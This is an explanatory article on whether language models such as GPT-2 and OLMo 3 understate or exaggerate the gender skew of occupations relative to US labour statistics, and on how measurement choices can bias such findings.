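# Do language models over-correct the gender skew of occupations?

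## Predicted shares, observed shares and the ways they can differ

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. When it writes about a worker, it usually has to choose the worker's gender, because a story in English soon needs a "she" or a "he". Researchers ask for a few thousand stories about the same job and compare the shares of women and men in them with labour statistics. This shows whether the model exaggerates the occupation's gender skew, understates it or gets it about right.

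Women made up 87.3% of registered nurses in the United States in 2025, 91.9% of secretaries, 1.8% of automotive mechanics and 13.9% of taxi drivers. These yearly averages come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in the set of tables that begins with *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. Each is an observed share, which is the percentage of workers in an occupation who are women, according to official statistics. The predicted share is the percentage of a model's gendered outputs for the occupation that refer to women. A model that over-corrects would predict too low a share of women for nurses and secretaries and too high a share for mechanics and taxi drivers, which is roughly what Hannah Kirk and colleagues found in 2021 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They classify occupations with more than 75% women as female-dominated and those with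 less than 25% as male-dominated, so nursing and secretarial work fall in the first group and the other two jobs in the second.

### What the labour statistics count

The observed shares come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly Census Bureau survey of about 54,000 households, according to the Julian Samora Research Institute's *Occupation and Industry of Employment by Race/Ethnicity and Gender in Michigan, 2020-2024*. These are sample estimates, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes no share for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, such as nurse midwives. The 2025 averages cover eleven months because a government shutdown stopped the October survey. Shares from before January 2020 may not be directly comparable with later ones, because BLS switched to a new list of occupations that month.

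The share also depends on which workers are counted. The BLS employment totals include part-timers, the self-employed and unpaid family workers. A fact sheet from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, IWPR (2026), covers only full-time wage and salary workers, among whom women are 86.1% of nurses and 91.2% of secretaries. These figures differ from the BLS shares by about a percentage point, which hardly matters here.

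The category chosen for each word matters more. "Mechanic" could mean an automotive mechanic (1.8% women) or an aircraft mechanic (8.1%), so a model that made 8% of its mechanics women would be over-predicting by the first figure and about right by the second. Taxi drivers are 13.9% women, while shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, listed separately in the same table, are 29.4%. The range is wider for "teacher", from 52.3% among postsecondary teachers to 97.1% in preschools and kindergartens. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, matched "nurse", "secretary" and "mechanic" to fairly close BLS categories. They had to use the whole group of education, training and library occupations for "teacher", and they used "Managers, all other" for "entrepreneur".

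BLS reports two sexes, so a study that uses its figures as a baseline cannot check how a model portrays non-binary workers. The figures also cover only the United States, though people use these models worldwide, and they include informal work only to the extent that people mention it to the survey interviewer. Whether a model ought to reproduce the observed shares is a separate question. Gadhia and colleagues, for example, treat the BLS data as a reference point rather than a target.

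### From next words to a predicted share

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The nurse picked up the phone because". It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Say "she" gets 60% and "he" gets 20%. The predicted share of women counts only the gendered words, so it is 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%. A researcher with access to the probabilities can calculate this share without generating any continuations.

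The other method is to let the model write and count the results. The program draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. At temperature 1, the probabilities are unchanged. At 0.5, the 3-to-1 advantage of "she" becomes 9 to 1, which raises its predicted share from 75% to 90%. Close to zero, the answer is "she" almost every time. Output is called modal when it gives the most likely gender nearly every time instead of varying it in proportion to some share. This can also happen at ordinary temperatures if the model's probabilities are lopsided enough.

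Two recent studies counted gender in different ways. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked four chat models for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, with gender as one of the fields. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from three of the models and 1,000 from the fourth. They sent every request separately, because a model that can see its earlier answers might start balancing women against men. Gadhia and colleagues asked for short stories instead, then had a second language model read each story and label the worker male, female or neither. They dropped the "neither" stories when they estimated the odds that a worker was a woman.

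The number of stories also affects how far an observed share is likely to fall from the model's true share. If the true share for nurses is 88%, the share observed in 20 stories has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about a third of a point for 10,000 stories. Gadhia and colleagues generated 20 stories at a time, but pooling across temperatures and levels of education gave them 160 per occupation for each version of their model.

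"Version" needs explaining, because the same model can give different shares at different points in its training. A base model has learned only to predict text, from a very large collection of it. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Gadhia and colleagues studied OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. Post-training has three stages in this case:

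- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers (about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses);
- direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other;
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which it practises on tasks that a program can mark automatically.

A base model is not trained to follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a story to continue, but asked the later versions to write a story. A comparison between a base model and an assistant therefore usually changes the prompt as well as the training.

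### Five patterns

The predicted share of women may match the observed share across occupations, apart from sampling noise. If the model pulls toward parity, its predicted shares are closer to 50% than the observed ones, so it under-predicts women in female-dominated jobs and over-predicts them in male-dominated jobs. If it exaggerates the skew, its predicted shares are further from 50% than the observed ones. The model may also shift toward women, predicting a higher share of women than observed across occupations, whichever gender dominates them, or shift toward men, predicting a lower share across occupations.

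van der Linden and colleagues use much the same five, under the names reality, stereotype reduction, stereotype exaggeration, overrepresentation and underrepresentation. They also point out that a model may combine them, which turns out to be a real nuisance when it comes to reading results.

### Slope and intercept

With dozens of occupations to compare, researchers usually fit a line. In percentages it reads:

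predicted share = intercept + slope × observed share

A perfect match has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the model understates the differences between occupations, and a slope above 1 means it exaggerates them.

The intercept is easier to misread. A model might multiply every occupation's distance from 50% by 0.7, so that a job 10 points above parity ends up 7 points above it. This model has no general tilt toward either gender, yet its intercept is 15%, because the intercept is the predicted share of women in an imaginary occupation that has none. A general shift has to be read near the middle of the line, but the result depends on the point chosen. At an observed share of 50%, this model predicts 50%. Van der Linden and colleagues measure the shift at the median observed share, which for women in their 41 occupations is about 36%. The model would predict about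 40% there, and a reader could mistake the 4 extra points, which come from compression, for a small shift toward women.

Percentages have another drawback, which is that they run out of room. A model cannot add 15 points to an occupation that is already 88% women. Odds avoid this. If 88% of nurses are women, there are 88 women to every 12 men, or odds of about 7.3 to 1, and one can multiply those odds by anything without the share ever reaching 100%. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio: zero at an even split, positive when women are the majority, negative when men are. Tripling the odds adds the same amount to the log-odds, about 1.1, whatever the occupation. So the line becomes:

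log-odds of predicted share = intercept + slope × log-odds of observed share

Parity is now the zero point, so the intercept directly shows the general shift and the slope shows compression or exaggeration. Gadhia and colleagues report shifts in a closely related form, the odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of a woman change, so an odds ratio of 3 means the odds triple.

Slopes on the log-odds scale and the proportion scale are not interchangeable. Van der Linden and colleagues mix the two, using a logistic regression of the log-odds of the predicted share on the observed share as a proportion. Their raw coefficients for women range from about 7 to 28, and they convert these into deviations from 1 before interpreting them.

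### Why both ends matter

The following examples use invented models and assume that the observed share of women is 88% for nurses and 3% for mechanics. These are roughly the BLS figures after pooling the different kinds of nurse and the different kinds of vehicle and aircraft mechanic.

Model A multiplies each occupation's distance from 50% women by 0.7. Nurses are 88% women, 38 points above parity, so the model predicts about 77%. Mechanics are 3% women, 47 points below parity, so it predicts about 17%. Model B triples the odds that a worker is a woman, from 7.3 to 1 to 22 to 1 for nurses and from about 0.031 to 1 to about 0.093 to 1 for mechanics. Model C divides the original odds by three. Model D multiplies the original log-odds by 1.5, which moves both occupations further from 50%.

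| Invented model | Nurses (observed 88%) | Mechanics (observed 3%) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: compression by 0.7 | 77% | 17% | pull toward parity |
| B: odds of a woman tripled | 96% | 8% | shift toward women |
| C: odds of a woman divided by three | 71% | 1% | shift toward men |
| D: log-odds multiplied by 1.5 | 95% | 0.5% | exaggeration |

A model pulls toward parity only if it predicts too few women in female-dominated jobs and too many in male-dominated ones, so an error in one occupation is not enough to show over-correction. Model C under-predicts women among nurses by 17 points, compared with 11 for model A, but it also predicts only a third of the few women who work as mechanics. It favours men everywhere, and its error can be larger among nurses because there are more women to under-predict. Models A and B both over-predict women among mechanics, but only A under-predicts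 them among nurses. Over-prediction among nurses is also inconclusive on its own, and models B and D differ there by only one point.

Fitting a slope does not solve this problem on the percentage scale. Model C divides the odds by three, which lowers the nurses' share by 17 points but the mechanics' share by only 2, because the mechanics started at 3%. A straight line through the two points therefore has a slope of about 0.82, which looks like compression. On the log-odds scale, the slope is exactly 1 and the intercept correctly captures the whole effect.

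Combinations of these effects are harder to identify. Suppose a model first compresses as model A does and then triples the odds of a woman. It predicts about 91% women among nurses and 38% among mechanics. Both shares are above the observed ones, so a check at the two ends would show a shift toward women but miss the compression, even though the gap between the two jobs has shrunk from 85 points to 53. An occupation near the middle helps to separate the two effects, such as photographers, who were 50.7% women in 2025 according to the BLS. Model A would predict almost exactly that share, while model B and the combined model would both predict about three quarters women. The prediction for photographers therefore shows the shift, and the smaller gap between nurses and mechanics then shows the compression.

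## The GPT-2 study that found a pull toward parity

The idea that a language model might over-correct comes from a study of GPT-2 by eight members of the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Society. *How True is GPT-2?* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared the jobs GPT-2 gave to women and men with US labour statistics and found a pull toward parity. A revised version, *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, repeated the finding and was presented the same year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

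GPT-2 is a base model, so it wasn't trained to be a polite or even-handed assistant. The researchers used the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because it was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They had asked OpenAI for access to the larger GPT-3 in October 2020 but received no reply. Their finding is about a small and now very old model, so it isn't enough to establish what current chat models do.

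### From prompts to predicted shares

Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening "The woman works as a" or "The man works as a" and had it fill in the job. In the studies described so far, the prompt includes the job and the model fills in the gender.

They also used 26 openings with an extra word for ethnicity, religion, sexuality or politics, such as "The Asian woman works as a". They generated 7,000 completions for each of these and for each of the two plain openings. Another 200 openings used a first name instead ("[name] works as a"), with 1,000 completions each, bringing the overall total to 396,000. The comparison between women and men as a whole uses only the 14,000 completions from the two plain openings.

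GPT-2 ran at its default settings, with a temperature of 1 and a random draw from the 50 most likely tokens at each step. The early version of the study gives the number of tokens as three, but three candidates for the first word could hardly produce the variety of jobs it reports.

The researchers then used the Stanford CoreNLP Named Entity Recognizer to pick out the job titles. It found no job title in 10.6% of the sentences from the 28 openings, partly because it did not recognise some descriptions, such as "volunteer", as jobs. A sentence with two jobs counted twice. The researchers merged near-duplicates such as "nurse" and "nurse practitioner" but kept "waiter" and "waitress" apart.

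Next, Kirk and colleagues took the 50 titles that GPT-2 produced most often and looked for each one in the BLS data for 2019, the last year before the pandemic. They matched 44. "Clerk" and "technician" could refer to too many jobs, and "consultant", "contractor", "translator" and "prostitute" had no entry. Three of the 44 ("waiter", "waitress" and "salesman") already specify a gender, so they are of little use for measuring the share of women in an occupation, and Kirk and colleagues left them out of the early version. Several of the remaining 41 titles share a BLS category, as "maid", "housekeeper" and "cleaner" do, which leaves 32 occupations to compare.

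The last step is a rescaling. GPT-2 had as many chances to name a job for a woman as for a man, but women were only 47.0% of employed people in 2019, according to the BLS table *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. The researchers therefore multiplied the women's figures by 0.94 (47 divided by 50) and the men's by 1.06 (53 divided by 50). Suppose an occupation makes up W% of the jobs GPT-2 gives to women and M% of those it gives to men. Then:

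predicted share = 0.94 × W / (0.94 × W + 1.06 × M)

Kirk and colleagues print only the multiplication, but without the division no occupation could come out above 94% women.

The adjustment gives a job that is equally common after both openings a predicted share of 47% women. It matters less near 0% and 100%, turning 90% into 89%, for example. Because it lowers the predicted share of women for every job, it cannot account for the extra women predicted in male-dominated jobs.

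### The result at the two ends

GPT-2 over-predicted the share of women by 8.7 percentage points on average in occupations with less than 25% women, and under-predicted it by 6.5 points in those with more than 75%. Kirk and colleagues write both figures with a percent sign, but they calculated them by subtracting the observed percentage from the predicted one. For an occupation with 10% women, GPT-2 would therefore typically predict about 19%. If the 8.7% were a relative change, the prediction would be just under 11%.

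The errors have opposite signs at the two ends, so a general shift toward either gender cannot explain them. The researchers describe the pattern as correcting for the skew in society, though they leave open whether a model should do that.

Each average covers few occupations. By the 2019 figures, twelve of the 32 are male-dominated and seven are female-dominated: childcare workers (GPT-2's "babysitter"), secretaries, receptionists, maids, nurses, social workers and teachers. Teachers only just qualify, because the four BLS categories that Kirk and colleagues list for them were together 75.2% women. Adding secondary school teachers, whom those categories leave out, would lower the share to 72.5% and take teachers out of the female-dominated group.

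Two other statistics describe the fit across all the occupations, but neither is good evidence for or against a pull toward parity. The first is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It is based on how many pairs of occupations are in the same order, by share of women, in reality and in the model's output. Kirk and colleagues report 0.628 for women, which means about 81% of pairs are in the right order, so GPT-2 clearly reproduced much of the real gender division of jobs. But a model that multiplied every occupation's distance from 50% by 0.7 would keep them all in order and score 1, so tau cannot distinguish compression from an exact match.

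The second is the mean squared error, which is 0.0238 for women. The researchers treat this as low, but it is an average of squared proportions. Its square root is about 0.154, so a typical miss is around 15 percentage points. This is much larger than the averages of 8.7 and 6.5, partly because it includes the occupations in the middle and partly because misses in opposite directions do not cancel out. GPT-2 got the general order of occupations right but often missed the share of women in a particular occupation by a wide margin.

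### Exceptions, and titles outside the comparison

Kirk and colleagues name five exceptions. GPT-2 under-predicted women among couriers, bus drivers and photographers, and over-predicted them among social workers and models.

| Exception | Observed share in 2019 | GPT-2's error | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 20.7% | too few women | male-dominated |
| Bus driver | between 45% and 49% | too few women | neither |
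| Photographer | 49.3% | too few women | neither |
| Model | 73.3% | too many women | neither |
| Social worker | 81.9% | too many women | female-dominated |

Of the exceptions, only couriers and social workers are in the groups behind the two averages. Photographers were so close to parity that a pull toward it could barely have moved them. If the list is complete, the other 27 occupations all moved toward 50%, which is a fairly consistent pattern for such a crude test. Some of the exceptions may also be noise, because the charts include any title with more than 35 mentions, and at 35 mentions a share of 20% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

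In an appendix, Kirk and colleagues list modeling among the jobs where GPT-2 predicted too few women, a small contradiction of their main text. The main text is more likely to be right, because "model" is the last title at the female end of the published chart of common titles, which runs from all men to all women.

The same chart includes several job titles that were left out of the comparison with BLS data, and these support the claim less well. Fewer than 10% of GPT-2's software engineers were women, compared with 18.7% of actual software developers in 2019. More than 90% of its massage therapists were women, compared with 83.6% in the BLS data. In both cases GPT-2 seems to exaggerate the skew, although the samples may be small. "Private investigator" is next to "mechanic" near the male end of the chart, but 47.6% of actual private investigators were women. The oddest case is "cashier",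 which is second from the male end, further out than "software engineer", although 71.2% of actual cashiers were women. Sampling error can't plausibly explain that gap of more than 60 points.

None of these four titles was among the 50 that the researchers tried to match, so the published averages remain correct for the occupations they cover. But the researchers found the pull toward parity in the jobs GPT-2 generates most often, and it may not extend to rarer ones.

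### Nurses, secretaries, mechanics and taxi drivers

All four occupations fit the pattern. Kirk and colleagues report that GPT-2 predicted too few women among nurses and secretaries and too many among mechanics and taxi drivers. Their charts don't print the values, so only the direction of each error is certain. In 2019, the observed share of women was 88.9% among registered nurses and 93.2% among secretaries.

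Two of these occupation names are a little misleading. The BLS category for secretaries also covers administrative assistants, so the researchers averaged GPT-2's results for "secretary" and "assistant". The chart of titles with more than 35 mentions includes "assistant" but not "secretary". At least half of the result for secretaries therefore comes from a vaguer word, which could also describe a shop assistant or a research assistant. "Taxi driver" similarly includes "chauffeur" and plain "driver".

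### Women among nurses and nurses among women

The same 14,000 completions also look heavily stereotyped. Nurses were 11% of the jobs GPT-2 gave to women, while about 4% of employed women are nurses in reality. Yet women made up a smaller share of GPT-2's nurses than of real nurses, which seems strange.

The two figures answer different questions. "Nurses among women" takes all the women and asks how many are nurses. "Women among nurses" takes all the nurses and asks how many are women, so it also depends on how often GPT-2 makes a man a nurse. With nurses at 11% of women's jobs and, say, 1% of men's, the formula gives:

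0.94 × 11 / (0.94 × 11 + 1.06 × 1) = 10.34 / 11.40 = 91%

If the men's figure rises to 2% and nothing else changes, it becomes:

0.94 × 11 / (0.94 × 11 + 1.06 × 2) = 10.34 / 12.46 = 83%

The first result is slightly above the observed share of 88.9% and the second is well below it. The two cases differ by one percentage point of the men's completions, or about 70 sentences out of 7,000. The women's completions are equally stereotyped in both.

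By the same formula, GPT-2 would have had to make 1.2% of its men nurses to match the observed share of women among nurses. It predicted too few women, so it must have made more than 1.2% of its men nurses. Only about 0.4% of employed men were actually registered nurses. That estimate combines the number of nurses with the total number of employed men in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex*.

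| | GPT-2 | United States, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses among women | 11% | 3.9% |
| Nurses among men | more than about 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Women among nurses | less than 88.9% | 88.9% |

GPT-2 therefore named nurses too often for both genders. It overstated the share of nurses nearly threefold among women and by an even larger factor among men, so women make up a smaller share of its nurses than of real ones. The researchers suggest that web text may over-represent exceptional cases, such as men who are nurses, but the calculation holds whatever the cause.

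The effect is just as sensitive to small counts at the other end. Mechanics were 3% of the jobs GPT-2 gave to men. If they were 0.1% of the jobs it gave to women, the predicted share of women among mechanics would be about 3%. If they were 0.3%, a difference of only 14 sentences out of 7,000, the predicted share would be about 8%. At both ends, the pull toward parity depends on how often GPT-2 produces a rare combination of gender and job, even when its typical output is a stereotype.

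That typical output was narrow, especially for women. Kirk and colleagues found that waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher made up 41% of the jobs GPT-2 gave to women. The five most common jobs among real American women accounted for 17%. For men, the top five accounted for 24% in GPT-2's output and 14% in reality. (The study's text gives 10% for real men, but the five shares in its table add up to 14%.) Half of the completions for women came from 8 jobs, compared with 16 for men.

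The most common job of all was "waitress", which made up 14% of GPT-2's predictions for women, although only about 2% of employed women waited tables in 2019. This large error doesn't affect the averages of 8.7 and 6.5, because the word specifies a gender. "Waiter" made up 4% of the predictions for men. If the two words are treated as one occupation, the predicted share of women is roughly 76%, while the real share was 71.3%. The 76% is a rough figure because it ignores any men GPT-2 predicted to be waitresses and any women it predicted to be waiters, but it is further from parity than the real share.

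So it is misleading to describe GPT-2 as less stereotyped than the labour market without saying which question is meant. GPT-2 understated how segregated many occupations were by gender, and it greatly overstated how concentrated women were in a few of them. Someone who asks GPT-2 to invent a woman's career will mainly notice the second error. The first would matter more to someone who starts with a nurse and wants to know the nurse's gender, but the study did not test this directly and instead calculated the answer from completions in which the gender came first.

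### The checks with XLNet and first names

Kirk and colleagues repeated part of the work with XLNet, a text generator from the same period and the second most downloaded on Hugging Face. In the early version of the paper, they collected 14,000 completions of the two plain openings. Their extraction program found no job title in almost a third of the completions, about three times the rate for GPT-2.

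XLNet was even more repetitive. Five jobs accounted for half of the women's completions and 11 for half of the men's, and "maid" alone made up 27% of women's jobs. For the published version, the researchers extended the check to the other openings and reported consistent results across the two models.

That consistency concerns the variety of jobs and the stereotypes in them. The study did not compare XLNet's shares with BLS data, so the 8.7 and 6.5 have no XLNet counterparts, and the study's evidence for a pull toward parity comes from GPT-2 alone.

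In XLNet's output, 27% of the women and 5% of the men were maids. After the same rescaling, the predicted share of women is roughly 83%, below the observed 89.0% for maids and housekeeping cleaners. This agrees with the GPT-2 result, but a general shift toward men could also explain a lower share of women in a single female-dominated job.

Using first names changed the results more than changing the model did. When the prompt used a name instead of "the woman" or "the man", GPT-2 gave both genders much the same jobs, with writer, consultant, journalist and lawyer near the top for each. It still linked nurses with women and mechanics with men, but less strongly. Kirk and colleagues did not compare these 200,000 completions with labour statistics either. A weaker link between gender and job would bring the predicted shares closer to an even split, so the size of the pull toward parity probably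 depends on how explicitly the prompt mentions gender.

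## How the measurement itself can move shares toward the middle

Many measurement errors blur the differences between occupations, making a job's gender split look more balanced than it is in the model's output. A researcher could therefore find a pull toward parity in a model that has none. For GPT-2, the gaps to explain are the 8.7 points too many women that Kirk and colleagues found in male-dominated occupations and the 6.5 points too few they found in female-dominated ones.

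### Misread gender

Suppose a program reads a model's stories and gets the worker's gender wrong in a fraction e of them, equally often for women and men. If the true share of women is p, the program correctly counts p(1 − e) as women and wrongly adds (1 − p)e who are men. Together:

measured share = p(1 − 2e) + e

At e = 5%, a true share of 90% is measured as 86%, and a true share of 3% is measured as 7.7%. Only a true share of 50% is measured correctly.

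The errors may be more common for one gender than the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out the general case for language models that mark answers as right or wrong, and the same arithmetic applies to labeling people as women or men. If a program mistakes 30% of men for women and 10% of women for men, it overstates the share of women when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%. Unequal errors therefore look like compression combined with a shift toward one gender.

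Actual error rates vary a lot. Gadhia and colleagues tested their classifier on 9,600 stories whose prompts had specified the worker's gender. The classifier's label matched the prompt in 90.5% of the stories, gave the opposite gender in 5.5% and gave no gender in 4.0%. Among the stories that received a gender label, the error rate was 5.7%, which is enough to make a true share of 90% measure as 85% and a true share of 3% measure as 8.4%. The classifier's real error rate may be lower, because the model writing the stories could sometimes have ignored the prompt and written about a worker of the other gender.

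Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, checked two ways of labelling a character's gender against human judgements of 200 stories. A language model was right 98.5% of the time, and its few mistakes never confused a woman with a man. Counting pronouns was right 91.0% of the time, mostly because it included other characters' pronouns. An accurate labeller therefore barely moves shares toward the middle, while a crude one could move them by several points.

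Mislabelling can also exaggerate a skew. If a story about a nurse contains no clue to gender, a labeller that falls back on the stereotype will count the nurse as a woman. If the labeller mislabels men and women at the same rate *e*, the true share can be recovered as (measured share − e) / (1 − 2e), but this fails if the errors depend on the occupation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows the same problem in content moderation, where the correction goes wrong if the labeller makes more errors on some kinds of item than others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the labeller is poor, because the denominator approaches zero.

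None of this can explain the GPT-2 result, because Kirk and colleagues put the gender in the prompt and so did not have to read it from the output.

### Outputs with no clear gender

A study that asks for names has to do something with unisex ones, and a study that asks for stories has to do something with "they". Dropping them leaves the share among the rest unchanged. Splitting them evenly between women and men mixes the share with 50%. If they make up a fraction m of the outputs, then:

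measured share = (1 − m)p + 0.5m

This is the previous formula with m = 2e, so splitting 10% of outputs evenly moves the share toward 50% as much as mislabelling 5% does. The fraction can be large. When Che and colleagues instructed two models not to infer gender from the occupation, about half of the stories left gender unstated. Splitting those stories evenly would turn a share of 90% into 70%.

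### Floors and ceilings

If an occupation is 3% women, a model can underestimate that share by at most 3 percentage points but overestimate it by up to 97. Random errors therefore tend to make the average prediction too high for occupations with very few women and too low for those with very many. These errors have to be in the model's own probabilities, because sampling noise alone doesn't change the share on average.

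Suppose a model has no tendency toward parity but gets every occupation's odds wrong by a factor of 2.5, too high half the time and too low the other half. For an occupation with 10% women, it would predict 21.7% or 4.3%, which averages 13.0%. For one with 88% women, it would predict 94.8% or 74.6%, which averages 84.7%. The model would appear to over-predict women by 3.0 points in the first occupation and under-predict them by 3.3 in the second. Across a mix of occupations like the one in the GPT-2 study, errors of this size would produce a typical miss of about 15 points, which is what GPT-2 had. By this rough estimate, the limits of the scale could account for up to a third of the 8.7 points and half of the 6.5.

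Random misses can't explain how consistent the result was, though. They would go toward 50% in only about half of the occupations. If Kirk and colleagues list every exception, 17 of the 19 male- or female-dominated occupations moved toward 50%. The chance of getting at least 17 heads in 19 tosses of a fair coin is about 1 in 2,700.

The wording of the prompt is a likely source of misses, since the comparison uses a single sentence pattern. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested how much such patterns matter in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. With the pattern "[person] is [trait]", the model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. The study tested traits rather than jobs, but shifts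 this large suggest that wording could affect results for jobs too.

Some evidence suggests that short templates make GPT-2 look more skewed. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) reports that, in the same small version of GPT-2, the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was about three times as large after template prompts as after natural sentences. Part of that difference may reflect how likely any pronoun is to come next, because the gap has to be small when both pronouns are unlikely.

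### Errors in the observed share

The labour statistics contain errors too, and these flatten a fitted line. If V is the variance of the true shares across occupations and E is the variance of the errors in the figures used for them, then on average:

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Random errors in the observed shares spread the points out sideways, which makes the fitted line shallower. This effect is called attenuation. Random errors in the predicted shares only scatter the points around the line. Suppose the true shares have a standard deviation of 30 points and the errors in the observed shares have one of 10. The slope is then multiplied by 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.9, so a model that matched the true shares perfectly would appear to have a slope of 0.9.

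Comparing averages at the two ends does not avoid the problem. Some occupations fall below 25% women partly because the survey sample happened to include too few women. Their true shares are, on average, higher than the survey's figures, so even a perfect model would seem to over-predict women in these occupations.

Sampling error in the BLS data is probably too small to matter much. The survey reaches roughly one US household in 2,400, so an occupation with 50,000 workers, the smallest for which BLS publishes a share, would have only about 20 people in the sample each month. Nursing would have more than 1,000. Larger errors come from comparing a job title with the wrong group of workers.

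### Job titles and categories that do not match

Kirk and colleagues averaged GPT-2's predictions for "taxi driver", "chauffeur" and "driver" and compared the result with a single BLS category. "Driver" could also mean a bus driver, and nearly half of bus drivers were women. If GPT-2 predicted 12% women for each of the two specific titles and 36% for "driver", the average would be 20%, and the extra 8 points would come entirely from the vaguer title. A vague title usually covers several occupations, so its share tends to be less extreme than that of the most skewed one.

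Waiters and waitresses are the clearest example of the problem. Kirk and colleagues matched "waiter" with the number of men in the BLS category and "waitress" with the number of women. This effectively sets the observed share of women at 0% for "waiter" and 100% for "waitress", so any deviation has to be toward the middle.

A mismatch can also have the opposite effect when the statistics cover a broader group than the job title. Gadhia and colleagues compared "engineer" with all architecture and engineering occupations, and "scientist" with a group that includes the social sciences. If the broad group is more gender-balanced than the specific job, an accurate prediction for that job looks exaggerated. In *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) had to combine flight attendants, parking attendants and several other jobs under "attendant", and used police officers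 for "sheriff". Matches like these add error in both directions.

The job-title program could have caused a subtler error in the GPT-2 study. Kirk and colleagues counted a sentence twice if it contained two job titles, so "The woman works as a receptionist for a mechanic" might add a woman to the mechanics. Just 14 such sentences could raise the predicted share of women among mechanics by about 5 percentage points. The researchers limited each sentence to ten words, which leaves little room for a second job, but they do not report how often a second title appeared.

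Another mismatch is in time and place, because GPT-2 learned from text written in many countries and years, while the study compares its predictions with the US workforce in 2019. Kirk and colleagues defend this choice partly with traffic figures for Reddit, which they use as a guide to where the training text came from. Half of Reddit's traffic came from the US, and another 7% each came from Canada and the UK. Mixing countries can move shares toward the middle. If three quarters of the text about nurses reflected a workforce with 89% women and the rest reflected one with 75%, a model that copied the mixture would predict 85.5%. Older text, by contrast, would more likely shift shares toward men in occupations that women have since entered.

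Ju and colleagues warn that text and labour statistics may come from different cultures and periods, although they expect little harm from comparing Reddit posts up to 2019 with figures for 2023. One remedy is to use a separate baseline for each country. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) does this with surveys of people's views in countries including India, Kenya and Nigeria.

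### Temperature and top-k

When a model chooses between two words, temperature divides the log-odds. If "she" has a share of 90%, its odds are 9 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, which is a share of 75%. At 0.7, they rise to about 23 to 1, or 96%. A temperature above 1 therefore moves shares toward 50%, and one below 1 exaggerates the skew.

Whole stories follow this rule only loosely. Che and colleagues studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They compared the share of women in its stories with the probability it gave to a woman before writing anything. Under one method of choosing which blanks to fill, the log-odds slope fell from 1.81 at a temperature of 0.3 to 1.16 at 0.7 and 0.57 at 1.3. The rule would give 3.3, 1.4 and 0.8. The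 text also deteriorated. At a temperature of 1, 87% of the stories contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, although they were meant to be in English.

LLaDA's default sampling method favours blanks for which it has drawn a likely word, and with this method the slope stayed above 1.4 at every temperature tested. A study of this model could easily report an exaggerated skew caused by the sampling method.

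In ordinary language models the effect may be smaller. Che and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B wrote about women in 78.6% of stories at a temperature of 1 and 81.7% when it always chose the most likely word. These are averages over 60 occupations, so they could hide opposite changes in occupations with high and low shares of women. Gadhia and colleagues found a stronger effect in OLMo 3, estimating that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 cuts the odds of a woman by about 60%. This would fit a move toward parity if most of the stories were about women, but their regression applies the same change in odds to every occupation, so it can't distinguish shares moving toward the middle from a general shift toward men. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that, for prompts with no earlier pronoun, the link between pronouns and stereotype scores in OpenAI's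 GPT-OSS-20B weakened at higher temperatures.

Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. This doesn't change the split between "she" and "he" if both are kept, but if only one is kept, the share becomes 0% or 100%.

Neither setting explains the GPT-2 result. The temperature was 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The cut-off of 50 tokens would mostly remove rare pairings, such as women who are mechanics, and so push shares away from parity. Kirk and colleagues also tried other settings, with 1,000 sentences for each gender at each one. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-2 gave men one job and women two, compared with 228 and 250 different jobs at the default. They reported the variety of jobs but not the share of women in each, so the effect on the gaps is unknown.

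### What could produce gaps of 6 to 9 points

The table shows how large each error would have to be, acting alone, to raise an occupation's 10% share of women by 8.7 points or lower an 88% share by 6.5 points. The row on observed shares assumes that the true shares average 40%, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

| Source of error | Size needed | In the GPT-2 study |
|---|---|---|
| Misread gender | 9–11% of labels | Impossible, as the prompt gives the gender |
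| Unclear outputs split evenly | 17–22% of outputs | No such split |
| Random misses near 0% and 100% | odds wrong by a factor of about 4 to 5 | Could explain part of the size, but not the consistent direction |
| Errors in the observed share | standard deviation of 12–19 points | Plausible only for poorly matched titles |
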